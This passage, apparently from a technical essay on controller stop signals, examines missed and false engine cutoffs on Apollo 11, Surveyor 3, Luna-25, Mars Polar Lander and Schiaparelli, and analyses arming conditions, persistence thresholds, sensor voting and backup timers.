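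Retraining doesn't remove the reliance on sensors either, since a policy may learn to stop by reading the same contact flags. Using both remedies gives better protection against a lost or faulty guard. The engineer can install the guard first, then retrain the policy with it active and penalize blocked proposals. Afterwards, the engineer should test with the guard on and off, logging both the policy's proposals and the engines' actual firings. If the policy still proposes firing an engine on most steps after touchdown, only the guard is keeping the engines off.

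## When the stop signal fails: engines on real landers

A contact check and an outside guard both need a signal that the craft has landed, and that signal can be wrong in two ways, both of which have happened on spacecraft. In a missed stop, the task is over but the signal never comes, so the engines keep firing. In a false stop, the signal comes too early and the engines cut out while the craft still needs them.

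Engineers designed these controllers by hand rather than training them with a reward, so these cases can't show how training produces a residual action. But a learned policy that reads the same kind of sensor can stop too late or too early for the same reasons.

### Why Apollo's autopilot fired on the ground

The Apollo lunar module had a large descent engine and a set of small thrusters, called jets, that controlled its attitude (the direction it faced). In simplified form, the autopilot compared the measured angle θ with the commanded angle $\theta_c$ and fired the jets whenever

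$$|\theta_c - \theta| > \delta$$

Bossart, Delashmit and colleagues (1969), in *Apollo 11 DAP Postflight Analysis*, give the tolerance δ as 1 degree for that mission's powered descent. (DAP stands for digital autopilot.)

In flight, a burst from the jets turns the craft and shrinks the error. But if the module settles on a slope that tilts it 4 degrees away from the commanded angle, the ground holds the legs in place. The error stays at 4 degrees after each burst, so the autopilot fires again. The simulated lander's flight rules cause the same repeated firing when their conditions stay true on the ground.

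Apollo crews had to stop the jets by hand. Eyles, in *LGC-Astronaut Interfaces During Landing*, gives the procedure, which depended on the landing program the computer was running:

- In P66, the pilot steered while the computer controlled the rate of descent. Pressing the PROCEED key after touchdown set the attitude errors to zero, and the jets stopped.
- In P65, the computer flew the whole landing. PROCEED stopped the jets for two seconds at most, because the guidance equation was still issuing attitude commands, and each new command could create a new error. The crew had to switch the autopilot to "attitude hold", which locked the guidance commands out.

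The difference applies to any controller that stores an error. Clearing the error helps only if no upstream component is about to write a new one.

A later version of the software dropped P65 and gave P66 an automatic mode, in which the computer controlled attitude and cancelled any sideways speed. For that version, Eyles tells the crew to press PROCEED and also switch the engine-arm control to OFF. The notes give no reason for the extra step, which was probably added because the automatic mode, like P65, kept issuing attitude commands after touchdown.

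The crew confirmed the landing by selecting another program, P68, which displayed the module's position on the Moon. After that they could no longer abort at the push of a button, so Eyles advises selecting P68 only when the crew is sure they won't need to launch immediately.

Telemetry from Apollo 11 contains a clear case of a controller issuing commands after landing. The commands were for the actuators that tilt the descent engine, not for the jets. Counting from the touchdown time that Bossart and colleagues list, the sequence was:

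| Time after touchdown | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 s | The engine is disarmed, which cuts power to the tilt actuators |
| 100 to 128 s | The computer, still in P66, commands the actuators to move, apparently to bring the attitude error back within its limit |
| 134 s | The computer enters P68, and the commands end |

The actuators had no power, so the engine didn't move, and an observer of the module would have seen nothing wrong. But the command log shows that the controller still hadn't registered the landing almost two minutes later.

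The telemetry sampled these commands only once every two seconds, so it could have missed short ones. Bossart and colleagues found it too coarse for a detailed study of the touchdown. It therefore can't establish how long the jets fired after landing or how well the PROCEED procedure worked.

### Surveyor 3 and the missing 14-foot mark

Surveyor 3, the American lander that bounced twice on the Moon in April 1967, relied on radar rather than leg contact to stop its engines. At a height of 14 feet (4.3 metres), the radar was supposed to signal the three small descent engines to shut down and let the craft drop.

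The Jet Propulsion Laboratory's *Surveyor III Mission Report* (1967) states that one of the radar's beams lost its lock on the surface at a height of about 37 feet (11 metres). The evidence suggests that the radar's logic for rejecting false echoes rejected a true one, perhaps because the beams crossed a bump or hollow in the ground. At such a low speed, the radar had almost no chance of locking on again.

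Without the radar, the flight control system followed its fallback rule, which was to hold the craft's attitude fixed and keep the thrust at about 90% of its lunar weight. That is a sensible rule for a craft in the air, since it descends slowly and stays upright. On the ground it had two bad effects:

1. Surveyor 3 came down on a slope of about 10 degrees, and the contact tilted it. The flight control system raised the thrust for a moment to restore the old attitude. Together with the springs in the legs, this threw the craft back off the surface, downhill.
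2. With 90% of its weight supported, the craft fell back very slowly. It stayed up for about 24 seconds after the first touchdown and 12 seconds after the second.

The arithmetic for the second effect is simple. A craft that leaves level ground at speed $v$ comes down again after

$$t = \frac{2v}{g_{\text{net}}}$$

where $g_{\text{net}}$ is gravity minus the upward acceleration from the engines. Cutting net gravity to a tenth makes the hop ten times as long. With its engines off, Surveyor 3 would have come down about 2.4 seconds after leaving the ground at the same speed. By the same arithmetic, allowing for the downhill slope, the first hop reached a height of roughly 10 metres.

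The engines stopped when controllers on Earth sent a command, 35 seconds after the first touchdown and about one second before the third. The craft then moved only about a foot before coming to rest. Strain gauges in the legs had measured each impact, but the craft sent those readings to Earth as telemetry and did not use them to cut the engines.

Hard impacts didn't cause the damage. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory puts the leg loads at less than half those of Surveyor 1's normal landing, as expected with the engines still firing. But at the second touchdown, all of the craft's analog telemetry became unreliable, possibly because ionized exhaust around the craft let high-voltage equipment arc. Landing with the engines on probably also dirtied or pitted the camera's mirror, which added glare to the pictures. The mission still met all its objectives and returned more than 6,300 pictures.

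### Luna-25 and a timer set too late

Russia's Luna-25 crashed into the Moon on 19 August 2023, two days before its planned landing. Its engine was supposed to burn for 84 seconds to lower the orbit, but it ran for 127. Yury Borisov, then head of the space agency Roscosmos, called this the main cause of the crash (CNN, 2023). It was the same kind of missed stop as firing after a landing, because the engine kept running after it had lowered the orbit as planned.

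The engine should have stopped when the craft had changed its speed by the planned amount, $\Delta v^*$. A computer can work out the change so far by adding up the readings $a$ from an accelerometer:

$$\int_0^t a\,dt \;\ge\; \Delta v^* \quad\Rightarrow\quad \text{engine off}$$

Roscosmos reported that October that the onboard computer had most likely failed to turn on the accelerometer, according to SpaceNews. The control system received readings of zero, which always sum to zero, so the condition could never become true. The engine shut down on its timer, according to Roscosmos's explanation quoted in Interfax's *Luna 25 crash most likely caused by abnormal functioning*.

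Luna-25's backup timer worked as set, but the setting allowed a burn 51% longer than planned. Borisov also said engineers had tested the burn on ground simulators, though a simulated burn with a working accelerometer would never have needed the timer to stop it.

The computer had enough information to detect the fault, because the sensor shouldn't read exactly zero acceleration while the engine is firing. Such a reading means that either the engine hasn't lit or the sensor is wrong. Apollo's computer made a similar check more than fifty years earlier, displaying a warning if the measured change in speed fell below a threshold. Eyles tells crews that if the warning appears while the engine is running, an accelerometer may have failed.

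### Mars Polar Lander and a signal from the wrong moment

NASA lost contact with Mars Polar Lander on 3 December 1999, as it arrived at Mars. The JPL Special Review Board's *Mars Polar Lander/Deep Space 2 Loss* (2000) identifies a false stop signal as the most probable cause, based on the software and ground tests.

Each of the three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect touchdown. The software read each sensor every 10 milliseconds, and two positive readings in a row counted as a touchdown. One leg was enough to stop the engines, because thrust that continued for more than 50 milliseconds after contact could tip the craft over. The likely failure went as follows:

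1. The legs unfolded about 1,500 metres up, while the craft was still on its parachute. The jolt made at least one sensor report contact for a few hundredths of a second.
2. The software got two positive readings and stored a flag saying that this leg had touched down.
3. The jolt ended and the sensor went back to reading correctly. The software didn't clear the flag.
4. About a minute later, at a height of 40 metres, the software looked for faulty sensors by checking whether any of them was reporting contact at that moment. The sensor passed.
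5. The software then armed the cutoff, found a healthy sensor with its flag set, and shut down the engines.

The craft would have been descending at about 13 metres per second when the thrust ended, and it would have hit the ground at about 22.

Engineers had known about the jolt since a leg test in June 1997, and a system requirement barred the software from using the sensor data until the craft was near the ground. The software requirements left this out, so nobody wrote a test for it. A full test of the unfolding legs in June 1998 might have exposed the fault, but the sensors were wired incorrectly. Technicians fixed the wiring and checked that pushing up on the feet produced a signal, but they didn't unfold the legs again.

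The team tested a sensor that was permanently stuck on, and the software handled it properly. The flaw emerged only after the loss, during work on the next lander, when a test engineer pressed the touchdown button too early, released it, and was surprised that the engines later shut down. The fix was one line of code that resets the flag at every reading.

The craft sent no data during its descent, so the evidence is indirect. In each of two tests on the sister lander, run in cold, thin air like that on Mars, at least one leg gave a false signal long enough to cause the shutdown. That makes the explanation strong, provided the craft was still working when it reached that stage of the descent. *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*, published by SpaceNews, describes the evidence as "compelling" but notes that other failures remain possible.

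The European lander Schiaparelli failed in a similar way at Mars in October 2016. A saturated rotation sensor corrupted the computer's estimate of the craft's tilt, so the computer calculated a height below ground level. It shut down the thrusters after about three seconds of firing, while the craft was still several kilometres up.

### The cases compared

| Craft | Stop signal | What went wrong | Backup | Consequence |
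|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo 11, 1969 | Crew selects P68 | Computer keeps commanding the engine's tilt until then | Disarmed engine, with no power to the actuators | None |
| Surveyor 3, 1967 | Radar mark at 4.3 m | Missed: radar loses lock at 11 m | Command from Earth after 35 s | Two rebounds, damaged electronics |
| Luna-25, 2023 | Planned change in speed | Missed: accelerometer is off | Timer, at 127 s instead of 84 s | Crash |
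| Mars Polar Lander, 1999 | Contact at any one leg | False (probable): signal from unfolding legs | Check for stuck sensors, which the sensor passes | Fall from 40 m, loss of the craft |
| Schiaparelli, 2016 | Calculated height | False: wrong tilt gives a height below ground | None that prevented the shutdown | Fall from several kilometres, loss of the craft |

Whether a controller should lean toward stopping the engines early or late depends on the machine and the moment. A false stop in the air destroyed the craft both times, while Surveyor 3 survived a missed stop on the ground. But Luna-25's late stop was fatal, and Mars Polar Lander would have risked tipping over if its engines had run for even a tenth of a second after contact.

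### When to arm the check

The simplest protection against a false stop is to ignore the signal until a landing is possible. Mars Polar Lander's false contacts came about a minute before the craft reached 40 metres. If the software had counted only readings taken below that height, the false contacts would have done no harm, and the engines would have stopped just as quickly after a true landing.

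Arming the check should therefore also reset any counter, flag or average that feeds the stop condition. Mars Polar Lander's software waited until 40 metres before acting, but it then acted on a result stored earlier. A check that reads only the current state of the legs, like the contact flags in the simulated lander, can't fail in this way.

Arming the check protects against a false stop, but it can cause a missed one if the arming signal fails. If the software ignores the leg sensors until the radar reads 40 metres, and the radar fails higher up, the leg sensors can't stop the engines even if they work.

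Arming earlier reduces this risk but exposes the check to more false signals. The Mars Polar Lander team first set the arming height at 12 metres and later raised it to 40. The radar couldn't measure heights below about 40 metres, so this was roughly the lowest height at which it could arm the check. A sensible addition is a second trigger, such as a fixed time into the final descent, that arms the check even if the radar has given no reading.

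### How long the signal must last

As with the simulated lander's guard, a longer wait prevents some false stops but also delays the correct one. The JPL Special Review Board's figures are detailed enough to calculate both effects.

Suppose the software reads a sensor every 10 milliseconds and needs $n$ positive readings in a row. A false signal that lasts $d$ milliseconds can start at any point between two readings, so the chance that it covers $n$ of them is

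$$P = \begin{cases} 0 & d \le 10(n-1) \\[2pt] \dfrac{d - 10(n-1)}{10} & 10(n-1) < d < 10n \\[4pt] 1 & d \ge 10n \end{cases}$$

After a true touchdown, the software needs between $10(n-1)$ and $10n$ milliseconds to collect its $n$ readings. The table applies this timing to a false signal that lasted 26.5 milliseconds in a test on the sister lander and to one of 33 milliseconds, the top of the range for Mars Polar Lander's own hardware.

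| Readings in a row | False stop from a 26.5 ms signal | False stop from a 33 ms signal | Delay after a true touchdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 0–10 ms |
| 2 (as flown) | 100% | 100% | 10–20 ms |
| 3 | 65% | 100% | 20–30 ms |
| 4 | 0% | 30% | 30–40 ms |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 40–50 ms |
| 6 | 0% | 0% | 50–60 ms |

Requiring five readings would have blocked both signals, but could have used up the whole 50 milliseconds and left no time for the engine valves to close. Requiring four would have left at least 10 milliseconds for the valves, but still let some of the longest signals through. Every row has a drawback. Clearing the flag was a much better repair because it removed these false stops without adding any delay.

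Persistence is more useful against brief noise in the last seconds of the descent, when the check has to be active. NASA's landing plan, *Entry, Descent And Landing*, has the craft slow to 2.4 metres per second and then descend at that speed. The descent from 40 metres takes about nine seconds, which gives roughly 2,700 readings across the three legs. If one reading in a thousand were wrong at random, a rule that stops the engines after a single reading would stop them falsely in about 93% of landings. Requiring two readings in a row would cut that to about 0.3%.

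The improvement is large only if each error is independent of the one before. The jolts from the legs lasted for several readings, so a second reading added almost no protection. Before choosing $n$, an engineer needs to know how long false signals last as well as how often they occur.

The acceptable delay also varies between machines. One stage of PX4's drone land detector lasts a quarter of a second, five times the delay Mars Polar Lander could allow. The simulated lander can safely wait the 0.2 seconds that its ten-step guard takes.

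### Independent sensors

More sensors help only if the rule for combining them suits the error that matters most. Suppose each of three leg sensors has a 1% chance of a false signal and a 1% chance of missing a true landing, all independent of one another:

| Engines stop when | False stops | Missed stops |
|---|---|---|
| any leg reports contact | 3% | 0.0001% |
| two of the three report contact | 0.03% | 0.03% |
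| all three report contact | 0.0001% | 3% |

Mars Polar Lander used the first rule, even though it is the most prone to false stops, because on a slope, waiting for a second leg to touch down could take longer than 50 milliseconds.

Voting among the leg sensors might not have saved the craft. In the second test on the sister lander, two legs gave signals long enough to count, because the same unfolding shook both. Having three sensors protects against the failure of one, but a shared disturbance can cause false signals in all three.

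Independent checks need different kinds of measurement. A leg switch responds to contact, an accelerometer to the jolt of landing, and a radar to height, and it's hard to think of one ordinary event that would mislead all three in the same way. Their readings also must not depend on a shared value that could be wrong. Schiaparelli's radar worked, but the computer used the faulty tilt to convert the radar's distance into a height, so the height was wrong too.

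*Landing is only the beginning* (Kelso, 2026) lists designing for sensor failures among the lessons from recent Moon landings. Kelso is a former Space Shuttle flight director who later managed commercial lander development.

### A backup timer

A timer limits the harm from a missed stop, because it needs no sensor except a clock. For a planned burn, the limit $T$ should satisfy

$$t_{\text{longest normal}} < T < t_{\text{shortest dangerous}}$$

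Luna-25's time limit was above the upper bound. If thrust could be as much as 5% below its expected value, an 84-second burn would take at most about 88 seconds. A 90-second limit would have allowed every normal burn and reduced the excess from 43 seconds to 6. The craft's survival would still have depended on how close the planned orbit came to the surface. If the lower bound is above the upper bound, no timer setting is safe and the burn needs a second sensor.

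A timer is less suitable for a landing, because a craft's height at a given time is harder to predict. Surveyor 3 first touched down about three seconds earlier than planned. A timer set to cut its engines ten seconds after the predicted touchdown would have run out 13 seconds after the actual one, when the craft was near the top of its first hop. The craft would have fallen roughly 10 metres and hit the ground at nearly 6 metres per second. In a normal landing, it would have dropped from about 4 metres and hit the ground at just under 4 metres per second.

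A safer design starts a short timer at the first contact. On Surveyor 3, such a timer could have cut the engines half a second after the strain gauges registered an impact, even without the radar's mark. The craft would still have bounced, but it would have come down in seconds under full lunar gravity. However, a false impact signal could start the timer in mid-air, so the timer needs its own arming condition.

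People on the ground can also act as a backup if there is time. Surveyor 3's controllers needed 35 seconds to shut off the engines, which was tolerable because the thrust was gentle and a radio signal reaches the Moon in just over a second. A signal to Mars takes minutes, so any backup for a landing there has to be on board.
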